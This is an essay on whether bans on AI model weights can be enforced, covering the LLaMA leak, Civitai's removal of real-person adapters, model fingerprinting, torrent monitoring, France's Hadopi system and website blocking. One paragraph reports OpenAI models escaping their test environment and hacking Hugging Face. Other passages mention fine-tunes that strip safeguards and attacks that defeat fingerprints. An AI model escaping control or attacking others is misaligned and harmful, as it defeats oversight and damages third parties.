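After a BitTorrent link to the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models appeared on 3 March 2023, users promptly put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the time Meta sent takedown requests, CyberScoop reported, anyone could easily get the model through several torrents.

One of the requests is public. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, an agent for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading the weights. The agent had looked at a "representative number" of other users' copies of the tool and believed that all or most infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub then applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

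The four LLaMA models have 118 billion weights between them, which take up about 236 GB at 16 bits each. A gigabit connection can download that in roughly half an hour, so seventeen days is ample time to copy them. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

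The takedowns did not make LLaMA unavailable. No one can say whether they reduced its use, because nobody counted the torrent downloads and Meta released a better successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. Meta also had a weaker legal tool than a ban would provide, because its notice relied on copyright and courts had not decided whether copyright protects model weights.

### The Civitai ban

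Civitai is a larger and more recent test. Many of the files on the site were adapters, small add-ons that make a general image model depict a particular person. Users often made sexual images of women with them, without the women's consent. Shortly before Civitai banned models of real people, Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 of them, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

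In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would hamper people who make images of real people, at least for a time. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models. Hawkins and colleagues had counted fewer, probably because they searched the site only for models tagged "Celebrity".

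Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting the models, and its users spent the time saving files. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, but the true share was probably higher, since the reporter could count only the copies he found and users were still uploading more. The copies had uninformative names such as "Test model", but a separate website listed where to find each one.

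Visitors to that website could look up a model by its SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Civitai had identified its files by the same hashes, so Hugging Face could have found unaltered copies automatically by comparing hashes, though altered copies are harder to detect. The models reappeared because a second host didn't act, and it isn't clear that its rules required it to. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's content policy that expressly forbade models of real people, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argued that the re-uploaded models broke the company's rule against sexual content made without consent. According to the same paper, some violating models stayed online even after removals.

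### Less use, or use somewhere else?

No study has compared downloads across all these sites before and after the ban, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that use moved elsewhere.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links from a 4chan board where people request fake nude images, covering 41 days from late January 2026. They found 1,451 working links to models that the publishers described as sexual. One public archive held 98.7 per cent of these, and 63 per cent of the models shared through the archive, about 900, had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. The study counted only working links, which excludes models that had vanished completely, so the figure doesn't measure how often deletion succeeds.

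Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied another 4chan board. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they read as a possible sign that people had moved there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they had no pre-ban level to compare with. They also recorded a user complaining that people now had to make celebrity models privately and that models of two particular women were nowhere to be found, so the ban had evidently made such models harder for this person to get.

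Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, had a proper baseline but studied a different event, the closure of MrDeepfakes. This major site for fake pornography closed in early May 2025 when a service provider dropped it. They used the amount of other pornography on three websites to estimate how many fake images people would have posted there if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Actual posting was at or above that estimate through September. Civitai deleted its models during the same months, so a sharp fall in production should have been visible, unless posts by users arriving from MrDeepfakes offset it.

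Casual users probably found particular models harder to get, but the number of fake images does not seem to have fallen. This is discouraging for a publication ban, though the Civitai case is a fair guide only to small models and easy modifications, and a poor one to the largest models. Civitai removed add-ons and left the general image models available. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a new add-on takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Retraining Kimi K3 would take far longer. The add-on files are also much smaller. At an assumed 200 megabytes each, all 5,000 re-uploaded models would take up one terabyte, less than a single copy of Kimi K3.

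### What removal costs lawful users

A hosting site can delete a file without knowing who uploaded it, but it may need to know in order to stop that person from uploading it again from a new account. A government could therefore require uploaders to prove their identity. The requirement would apply to everyone who publishes a model, and nearly all of them do so lawfully. Some have good reasons to use a pseudonym. For example, a Chinese developer might want to publish a version of DeepSeek's R1 that will discuss Tiananmen Square.

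A complete ban gives a host no reason to check who downloads a model, but its existing logs could endanger people who already have. When a government bans a model that has been public for months, those logs become a list of people who probably have a copy. Hugging Face may give user data to the authorities without the user's knowledge, according to ConductAtlas' *Government and Legal Disclosure*, and American investigators can obtain basic account and connection records with a subpoena that no judge has approved. The danger depends mostly on whether the law also forbids possession, which would make the list an obvious starting point for police who otherwise have little reason to ask for it. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring hosts to delete download records after a few weeks.

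Deleting records quickly would also protect users from data theft. Uren recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the company's systems during a test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. A government's test for hacking ability might well judge a model that is good at this kind of work too dangerous, and removing it would hurt defenders too.

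Hosts also remove lawful material when keeping it is riskier than deleting it. The DMCA encourages this, because a host that follows its procedure avoids liability for its users' infringements, as GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains. GitHub removed 403 repositories in response to one notice, though the agent had reviewed only a sample. Hosts also have political reasons for caution. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy lets it remove models case by case even if they break no listed rule.

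Without legal pressure, Hugging Face can be very permissive. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman on request and that only 3 per cent had any moderation. If hosts faced heavy fines for keeping a banned model but no penalty for deleting a lawful one, they would probably go from removing too little to removing too much. A small penalty for careless removals, or at least a duty to give reasons and restore files quickly, would help.

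Pressure through payment companies is harder to correct. Civitai changed its rules when processors objected, with no court order and no public standard for what it had to delete. The new rules banned all models of real people, including those that could be used for satire. A developer who loses a hosting site this way can't appeal to the payment company's regulator. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf, but a developer would have to prove the coercion, and a processor acting on its own is free to refuse service. Semafor reports that one payment company, Stripe, is also moving into the business itself by agreeing to buy OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many open-weight models.

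### Hosts in three jurisdictions

Civitai's users needed only one other large host that would take their files. A global ban would face the same problem if even one country let a host keep offering the weights. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to delete a model, ModelScope could still offer it from China. A Chinese order to ModelScope could likewise leave a copy on Hugging Face, which Chinese users could reach with a VPN even though China has banned the site. If both governments ordered a model deleted, a European host could still offer it.

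The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content but forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so a list of banned files would fit that law better than an order to inspect every new model. In the United States, federal law shields hosts from most liability for what users post. Congress would probably have to create a specific duty, as it did for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, whose removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the act covers people who post such images and the platforms that host them, but not those who distribute the tools used to make them. In China, officials can instruct a host directly to remove model weights.

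MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the main gap and proposes closing it by cooperating with China. He notes that the American and Chinese governments already work together against child pornography networks, and he suggests making safety compliance a condition of selling AI in the American market. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because neither government gains from child pornography, while China gains influence and customers from its open models. Uren reports that Beijing is nevertheless considering export restrictions on these models, because Chinese officials also worry about powerful models whose safeguards can be removed.

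If the three governments did agree, they could share a list of banned models and have hosts in each jurisdiction block them. Hosts could do this without identifying their visitors. The hard part would be deciding who may add to the list. A Chinese official might want to add a model that mocks Xi Jinping, and an American official might want to add one that competes with American models. The governments could leave less room for such additions by listing only models that have failed a published test for, say, biological or cyber weapons, with evidence that the other governments can check.

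## Recognising a banned model after it has been changed or compressed

A shared list of banned models would help a host only if the host could recognise those models among uploaded files. Exact copies are easy to find by hash matching, in which the host computes the SHA-256 hash of each upload and looks it up in the list. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never share one. Regulators could circulate the list safely, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash.

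Hugging Face already hashes files to avoid storing the same one twice. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that about 1.18 million of 5.69 million files from the site's model repositories were exact duplicates, often because someone had uploaded a popular model again without changing it. Checking those hashes against a ban list would take little extra work and give Hugging Face almost no new information about its users.

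Matching files by their SHA-256 codes fails as soon as a file changes. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that altering a single bit gives an unrelated code. That makes forgery impractical, but as Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorDex*, it also means that one changed byte hides everything a file still shares with its earlier version. A host can detect some of the shared content by hashing smaller pieces, such as tensors, the separate tables of numbers that make up a model. If somebody retrains only a few layers, the tensors in the other layers still match. But fine-tuning can adjust every tensor slightly, and quantisation rewrites nearly all of them, so an altered copy may not match anywhere.

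### Why image matching does not carry over

Companies that search for known images of child abuse have a similar problem, because people crop, resize and recompress pictures. They use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the picture does. A simple one shrinks the picture to a small grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the next. The software treats two hashes that differ in only a few places as a match. This works well partly because the same material circulates repeatedly. EDRi (2023), a European digital-rights network, cites an analysis in which Meta found that 90 per cent of the material it detected in late 2020 was visually similar to earlier reports.

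The nearest equivalent for weights is a measure that Wang and colleagues call bit distance, which is the average number of bits, out of 16, that differ between corresponding weights in two models. Unrelated models generally differed by more than 6 bits per weight and related ones by less. A cut-off of 4 bits correctly classified 93.5 per cent of pairs as belonging to the same family or to different families.

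However, bit distance works only if both models have the same shape and number format, so it can't compare a quantised copy directly with the original. It also measures the wrong thing for a ban, because a small distance between two models is good evidence that they share an origin but little evidence that they are equally dangerous. Two pictures that look alike are usually alike for legal purposes, but a light fine-tune can strip out a model's safeguards while barely changing most of its weights. Conversely, models with very different weights can produce the same answers.

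### Which derivatives count

A ban that covered only exact copies would miss most of the models people share. In early 2025 Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 99.6 per cent of the total. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21 per cent of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models trained further on large amounts of general text, and 4 per cent to quantised models.

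Merging is another common way to make a new model. In its simplest form, a user takes two models of the same shape and averages them:

merged weight = α × weight in model A + (1 − α) × weight in model B

If models are merged with α set to 0.7, the result is 70 per cent model A. Merging involves no training, so users can do it on a home computer, sometimes without a graphics chip, according to *Model Merging* (2026). About 30 per cent of the models on one Hugging Face leaderboard were merges. Because a merged model can have several parents, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for looking for only one.

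Uploaders often don't say which model they started from. When Lan and colleagues checked 2.75 million repositories in March 2026, only 25.8 per cent had a usable label naming the original model. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had no usable label.

A statute would have to say how closely a model must be related to a banned one before the ban applies to it. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of relatedness. Models of independent origin share nothing, models in the same series come from one developer's training process but differ in size, and models with a shared base began as copies of the same trained model. A ban on the largest model in a series shouldn't automatically cover the smallest, which may be harmless.

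Even a shared base can be too broad a criterion for a ban. Suppose someone fine-tunes a lawful model on data about pathogens, and a regulator bans the result. Every other fine-tune of the lawful model, including translation tools and homework helpers, has the same base. The law would have to cover only models derived from the banned version, and a test would have to distinguish them from the other fine-tunes.

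Other cases are harder to settle by asking whether a model descends from a banned one. A merged model might take 10 per cent of its weights from a banned model and have none of its dangerous abilities. Heavy quantisation or deliberate fine-tuning might also remove those abilities. But training a new model on the banned model's answers (distillation) could pass on a dangerous skill without copying any weights.

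A model's capability is closer to what legislators care about, but its descent is much cheaper to check. A workable rule might be to presume that any model with weights inherited from a banned one is also banned, unless its publisher shows that it passes the capability test. Few hobbyists could pay for such a test, so the regulator would need to offer a free one. Distilled models would need a separate capability test.

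### Tests for shared origin

Researchers have developed several model fingerprints, statistical tests of whether one model comes from another. Some require access to the model's weights, while others use only its answers.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare two models' weights directly. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, whose order comes from the random numbers used to start training. The test pairs every unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas if the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. The test measures how orderly the pairing is with a rank correlation and converts that into a p-value, the probability of a pairing at least this orderly if the two models were independent.

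The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the unrelated pairs, as they should be, and were below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the related ones. The test still worked on a model that researchers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

A full comparison means reading two complete files. The tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. It samples weights from the same positions in each model and computes, among other things, their cosine similarity:

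similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of sampled weights. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the Mistral 7B model scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. So quantisation barely affects this test, though it defeats exact hashing. The tool combines the similarity with three other measurements and reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90 per cent.

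If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the tester has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send two models the same random prompts and calculate how often both give the same next token:

μ = number of prompts with the same next token ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its parents. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if μ is significantly higher than the suspect's rate of agreement with every control.

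*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the two models' responses change in similar ways when neighbouring letters are swapped in a few words of each prompt.

| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 21 models, making 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 models, each with 8 possible parents | Named all 13 parents correctly, with no false match in 107 comparisons of unrelated models |
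| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | Found 80 to 90 per cent of derived models; 5 to 10 per cent of matches were wrong |
| Han and colleagues | Answers only | 149 models | Found 40 per cent of derived models when set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated ones |

The last two results are far apart, although both tests use only a model's answers. They were measured on different benchmarks, with errors counted differently. Han and colleagues fixed the share of unrelated models that a test may wrongly flag, which is the number a host needs. On that measure, reading a model's internal signals also worked better than reading its answers. REEF, a test that compares these signals, found 63 per cent of derived models on the same benchmark. A host has the model's files, so it can use this stronger kind of test.

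### How far to trust a match

All of these samples are small compared with a site that hosts millions of models. Bin Adil and Aamir found no errors in 107 comparisons, but a test with a true error rate of almost 3 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. They would need about 3,000 error-free comparisons to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. They acknowledge that their benchmark is small.

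The p-values in Zhu and colleagues' study are more encouraging. They differ so widely between related and unrelated models that a host could require overwhelming evidence of a match and still catch the related ones. But their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how developers trained the models, which somebody trying to hide a model's origin could violate. The researchers therefore built a more robust version, which still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch but lacks the guarantee. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Even without an attack, their tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a model made by adding layers to an existing one. Neither weight test can detect a distilled model, because it inherits no weights from the original.

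A poor test can also give the wrong answer. In January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, the head of a South Korean start-up, accused a rival, Upstage, of building its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, citing a 96.8 per cent similarity between certain parameters of the two. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch, so it could have lost its place. The company held a public session the next day and disclosed its training records. Its chief executive argued that these parameters look alike in almost any language model. Ko apologised a day later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Digital Today reported that a machine-learning researcher at another company, Kakao, had also concluded that the accusation was wrong.

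Nikolić and colleagues use control models to find out how similar unrelated models are, but Ko's comparison lacked this step. Upstage could answer within a day because it had complete records and a strong reason to publish them. A student who had uploaded a small model under a pseudonym might have neither. *DistDNA* (2026), a paper on another test that uses only a model's answers, concludes that similar answers alone cannot show that someone copied weights. It calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights, and for a process for contesting a match.

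### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if banned models are rare. Suppose a host holds 2 million models, of which 200 are copies of a banned one. Its test catches 95 per cent of those copies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other models.

- Correct flags: 200 × 0.95 = 190
- False flags: 1,999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 190 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 9 per cent

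The host would miss 10 banned copies and wrongly flag 10 lawful models for every banned one it found. Nikolić and colleagues reported that 5 to 10 per cent of matches were wrong, but 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two benchmarks were derived from others, so a match was likely to be right. If the same test were used on a real site, a much larger share of its matches would be wrong.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how the law defines a derivative. If the ban covered 20,000 descendants of a popular model instead of 200 copies, the same test would raise about 19,000 correct flags and 1,980 false ones, so 91 per cent would be correct. A longer ban list would lower that share. If the host compared each upload with 50 unrelated banned models, and each comparison had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false match, it would wrongly flag nearly 100,000 lawful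 models. Nikolić and colleagues recommend a stricter standard of proof as the number of possible parents grows.

A public site could manage 2,190 flags. One reviewer spending an hour on each would need a little over a year, and a second, independent test could remove most of the false flags first. The reviewer would be looking at files that the uploaders had already published. The harm comes mainly from deleting models automatically, before anyone has checked them.

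If a test scanned 10 billion private files a day and wrongly flagged only one in a million, a thousand times fewer than the test above, it would still raise 10,000 false flags daily, or 3.65 million a year. If 100 of the files scanned each day really were banned models, about 99 per cent of the flags would be wrong, and somebody would have to open each flagged file to find out which.

European officials made a mistake of this kind when they considered scanning private messages for adults grooming children. According to Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill*, they accepted that 10 per cent of alarms might be false, assumed there were a million grooming messages, and so expected 100,000 false alarms. The researchers Ross Anderson and Sam Gilbert replied that Europeans send 10 billion text messages a day, so a 10 per cent error rate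 would mean a billion false alarms. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on scanning people's devices, warned that raising the threshold for an alarm enough to keep the number of reports manageable would mean missing most of the serious cases.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection disputes such forecasts in its *EU academic letter response*. It points out that critics predicted a large number of false positives from PhotoDNA, a widely used system for matching known images, and that this never happened. That is a fair reply about matching known material, and exact hash matching of weights should be at least as reliable. It is less reassuring about tests that infer from partial similarity that two models are related.

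The figure of 10,000 false flags is probably too high for model weights, because hardly any private files contain them. Software could quickly rule out photographs and spreadsheets, which are usually too small and have the wrong format. If one file in 100,000 held weights, only 100,000 files a day would need a proper test. Even the weaker test, with its 0.1 per cent error rate, would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

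### What the tester has to read

Better tests can reduce false accusations, but every method described here still requires reading the model's file or querying the model. Doing this on a public repository intrudes little on privacy. A regulator can also test an online service by opening an account and sending its own prompts, without seeing those of other customers, although it may learn something about the company's choice of model that the company wanted to keep secret.

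To find banned models in private cloud folders, the storage company would have to examine its customers' files, nearly all of which would belong to people who have never downloaded one. Even a quick check to rule out photographs and spreadsheets would require inspecting some property of every file.

If a customer encrypts a file before uploading it, the company holds only what looks like random data. When two people encrypt the same model with different keys, the resulting files have no detectable resemblance, so neither a hash nor a fingerprint can match them. An enforcer therefore cannot recognise a banned model in encrypted storage unless someone inspects the file on the owner's device before it is encrypted, which is called client-side scanning.

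## Monitoring file-sharing networks and blocking websites

Peer-to-peer networks are much easier to monitor than encrypted storage. Strangers can share a file only if their computers can find one another, and an investigator's computer can find them in the same way. Film and music companies have monitored these networks since the early 2000s, so there is plenty of evidence about what monitoring achieves and how it leads to the wrong people being accused.

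### How BitTorrent works and how monitors watch it

To share a model over BitTorrent, someone first creates a torrent, a small file that lists the names and sizes of the model's files and contains a hash of each piece. Anyone who has the torrent can then join in:

1. The user's BitTorrent program contacts a tracker, a server with a list of the computers that are sharing the file. Together these computers form a swarm.
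2. The tracker sends back the IP addresses of some of them and adds the user's own address to its list.
3. The program downloads pieces from several of these computers and checks each piece against its hash.
4. Meanwhile it uploads the pieces it already has, so the person who started the swarm may need to send each piece only a few times.

BitTorrent programs can also pass addresses directly to one another, so shutting down a tracker doesn't necessarily stop the sharing.

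A monitoring company joins the swarm like any other user. In indirect detection, which takes less work, it copies the tracker's list of addresses and assumes that everyone on it is sharing the file. In direct detection, it connects to each address, downloads a piece and checks that the piece belongs to the forbidden file. Either way, the company sends the address and the time to the internet provider responsible for that address. The provider looks up which customer was using it and forwards a warning or, if the law requires, gives investigators the customer's name.

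BitTorrent gives its users' IP addresses to anyone who requests them, so joining a swarm to collect them doesn't involve intercepting private messages. The greater loss of privacy comes from the internet provider's records. A provider can match last week's address to a customer only if it has kept a log of who had which address, and that log covers all its customers, including those who have never used BitTorrent.

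The customer may also be the wrong person. As Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, argued in a court brief, an IP address identifies an account, not the people using the connection, who may include relatives, guests and neighbours with the Wi-Fi password. Providers also reassign addresses from one customer to another. TorrentFreak's *Innocent Cox Subscribers Dragged into Piracy Lawsuit* described a case in which the internet provider Cox had to identify the current holders of addresses that other people had used for piracy. Some of the current holders had not been Cox customers when the piracy took place.

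### The printers that received piracy notices

Indirect detection can lead to accusations against people who have shared nothing. Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks*, ran programs at the University of Washington that joined swarms but never uploaded or downloaded any part of a file. The programs asked each swarm's tracker for addresses every 15 minutes from 13 points on the university's network. The researchers received 206 false copyright notices while observing 55,523 swarms in August 2007, and another 281 while observing 27,545 swarms in May 2008; none of the notices they received was correct.

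In the 2008 round the researchers also tried to frame devices that had never run BitTorrent. Some trackers let a program register an address other than its own, a feature meant for people who connect through a shared address. The researchers used this feature to register the addresses of devices under their control. Three printers drew nine notices, a desktop computer drew five and a wireless access point drew four. Framing a device took a single web request, but it worked in only about 5 per cent of swarms because most trackers ignored the false address.

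In the experiment, several enforcement companies, working for different industries, sent notices without checking whether anyone had shared anything. The experiment didn't measure what share of all piracy notices are false, since the researchers behaved in a way that ordinary users do not. Notices can also reach the wrong person when nobody intends it. A student might close her laptop in a café while the tracker still lists her address, and the café's network might then give that address to the next customer.

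Direct detection would have prevented all 487 false notices, but it misses some people because firewalls can stop a monitor from connecting to their computers. Copyright companies had avoided it partly because of the cost. Piatek and colleagues estimated that checking all the swarms in their 2007 study would take 25 terabytes of traffic a month, ten times as much as copying lists. At that rate, about 450 megabytes per swarm, a regulator looking for banned models might have a hundred swarms to watch and need only 45 gigabytes a month. A publication ban could therefore require direct detection before anyone asks for a user's name. It should, because a false report about a dangerous model could lead to a police search, not just the annoying email that usually follows a false notice about a film.

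### HADOPI

France has run the best-documented attempt to monitor a whole country's file sharing. In 2010 an agency called Hadopi began warning people whose internet connections had been used for piracy, and the media regulator, Arcom, took over the work in 2022. Copyright owners collect the IP addresses of computers sharing their works and report them to Arcom, which asks internet providers for the subscribers' names.

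The subscriber first gets a warning by email. If copyright owners report the connection again within six months, the agency sends a second warning, usually by registered letter. After another report within a year, it can refer the case to a prosecutor. The usual charge is negligence, for failing to stop people from using the connection for piracy, with a maximum fine of €1,500. Prosecutors don't have to prove who was at the keyboard, because French law makes subscribers responsible for their connections. A subscriber can therefore be fined for failing to stop a lodger from sharing films. Early in the scheme, a member of the French National Assembly asked the government how the agency handled complaints from subscribers who blamed stolen Wi-Fi codes or mixed-up addresses.

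By then the agency had received more than 43 million reports and sent 1.24 million first warnings. Few cases reached a court, according to figures for 2019 that come mostly from TorrentFreak (2020), a news site about file sharing.

| Stage | Number in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Reports from copyright owners | About 9 million |
| First warnings | 619,687 |
| Second warnings | 208,104 |
| Notices at the third stage | 4,210 |
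| Cases sent to prosecutors | 1,750 |
| Court outcomes the agency learned of | 759 |
| Convictions | 128 |

The last two figures come from an Assemblée nationale report, which also lists 497 alternative measures, often including a fine. Some of the outcomes were for cases from earlier years. Even so, the agency sent prosecutors only about one case for every 5,000 reports.

In its first decade Hadopi sent 12.7 million warnings, cost taxpayers €82 million and produced €87,000 in fines, according to TorrentFreak. Fines are an incomplete measure of the scheme, because its purpose was to change behaviour. Its running costs have since fallen. Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) puts the cost of the warning system at about €1.3 million in 2024, with nine staff. More than €400,000 of that went to internet providers for looking up names. A single request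 can contain up to 40,000 IP addresses, so a small office can identify many people.

It is harder to tell whether the warnings reduced piracy. Arcom reports that the number of French people using peer-to-peer networks illegally fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025, and that three-quarters of the people it warns at each stage do not reoffend. But the agency can only count repeat offences that copyright owners detect, so someone who switches to a streaming site or uses a VPN looks the same to Arcom as someone who has stopped. The share of people who pirated using peer-to-peer networks fell from 73 per cent in 2009 to 18 per cent in 2025, when 80 per cent streamed or downloaded directly from websites. Arcom acknowledges that faster connections and cheap legal services would have caused part of this shift anyway, and France has no unwarned group for comparison.

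The warnings probably discouraged some people. In Arcom's survey, half of the recipients said they had uninstalled their peer-to-peer software, although people may give a regulator the answer it wants. The most useful finding for a publication ban is that file sharers moved to whatever the agency wasn't monitoring, much as Civitai's users moved their files to Hugging Face.

### When investigators may link an address to a name

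La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and three other organisations challenged the rules under which Hadopi processed this data. The French court hearing the case, the Conseil d'État, asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, to interpret European privacy law. The Court of Justice decided *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (C-470/21) in 2024 as a full court, which sits only in exceptionally important cases.

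The judges allowed governments to make internet providers log every customer's IP addresses, even to investigate minor offences. But providers must keep these logs strictly separate from data about what customers do online and where they are, so that nobody can combine the two into a picture of a person's private life. An agency then doesn't need a judge's approval each time it asks who was using an address, because a name alone reveals little.

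A name combined with the title of a pirated work can reveal details such as the subscriber's politics or sexual interests. The Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* explains the limit that the court therefore set. Before an agency links a person to pirated works a third time, it needs approval from a court or an independent body, which can't leave the decision to software alone.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the judgment disappointing, because the court no longer treated access to IP addresses as a serious intrusion by default. The group argued that this opened the way to mass, automated identification of internet users for petty purposes. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* also said the ruling partly departed from the court's strict earlier approach.

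On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled that the French system failed even this looser test and broke EU law, because it let Arcom make the third link without approval and didn't require providers to keep the logs separate. The court ordered the government to rewrite the rules. Until then, Arcom may still send the first two warnings, but it must first establish that the provider stored the data properly, unless the offence is serious, such as deliberately distributing pirated works.

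A legislature that feared a catastrophe would almost certainly treat sharing a banned model as a serious crime, so investigators would face fewer restrictions on tracing addresses than Arcom does with film pirates. Linking a name to a model often reveals less about a person than a list of films does, but a model trained for sexual role-play, or altered to discuss subjects a government censors, reveals a good deal about the person who downloads it. The legislature could apply the stricter rule to everyone and require a judge's approval for the first link as well. Judges could handle the extra work because there would be only a few swarms to investigate.

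### Whether internet providers must act

In the United States, copyright owners rely on internet providers to pass on warnings and to disconnect customers who keep ignoring them. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for failing to do this. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox had received more than 160,000 notices linking its customers' IP addresses to alleged piracy. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

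On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it encourages them to infringe or offers a service tailored to infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but criticised the majority for going too far. She thought providers now had little reason to keep following the DMCA procedure, because they no longer realistically faced the liability it protects them from.

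The ruling spares many households from losing their internet connection because of one person's actions or a monitoring company's mistake. It also means copyright law would do little to help enforce a publication ban, because internet providers now have less reason to act on copyright notices like those Meta used against copies of LLaMA. But the decision interprets copyright law and does not set a constitutional limit, so Congress could still require providers by law to identify or disconnect people who share banned models. That law would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

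### How blocking works

Governments that can't reach a foreign website often order local internet providers to block its domain name or IP address. To load a site, a browser needs the IP address of the server behind a domain name such as arcom.fr, and it normally asks the internet provider's domain name system (DNS) server for it. With DNS blocking, the provider refuses to answer or gives a false address. With IP blocking, the provider discards all traffic between its customers and the server's address.

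Neither method requires a provider to record who tried to visit the site, although a provider could. Blocking can therefore be much less intrusive than tracing people in a swarm. The main harm is to free speech, because both methods can also block lawful material. Most websites now encrypt their connections, so a provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not which page. To block one banned model on ModelScope, American providers would have to block the whole site, including every lawful model on it.

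IP blocking can also cut off unrelated sites, because many websites share one address. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Russian providers had blocked a site about electronic publishing because it shared an address with a collection of folk tales about cannabis. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the publisher's freedom of expression.

Blocking websites is even less effective against BitTorrent. A French court ordered four large internet providers to block The Pirate Bay and its copies for twelve months. This made new torrents harder to find, but people who already had a torrent could keep sharing because the files were on users' computers. Users can also replace the torrent file with a single line of text short enough to post anywhere.

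### Football and overblocking

Sports leagues have pushed blocking furthest, because a pirated match loses most of its value once it ends. In France, Arcom ordered 772 blocks to protect sports broadcasts in 2022 and 3,794 in 2024. More companies also have to carry out these orders. Arcom records that a Paris court first ordered internet providers to block illegal streams of English Premier League football on 10 October 2024. Two weeks later the court added Google and Cloudflare, which run DNS servers that people can use instead of their provider's. In May 2025 it added several VPN companies.

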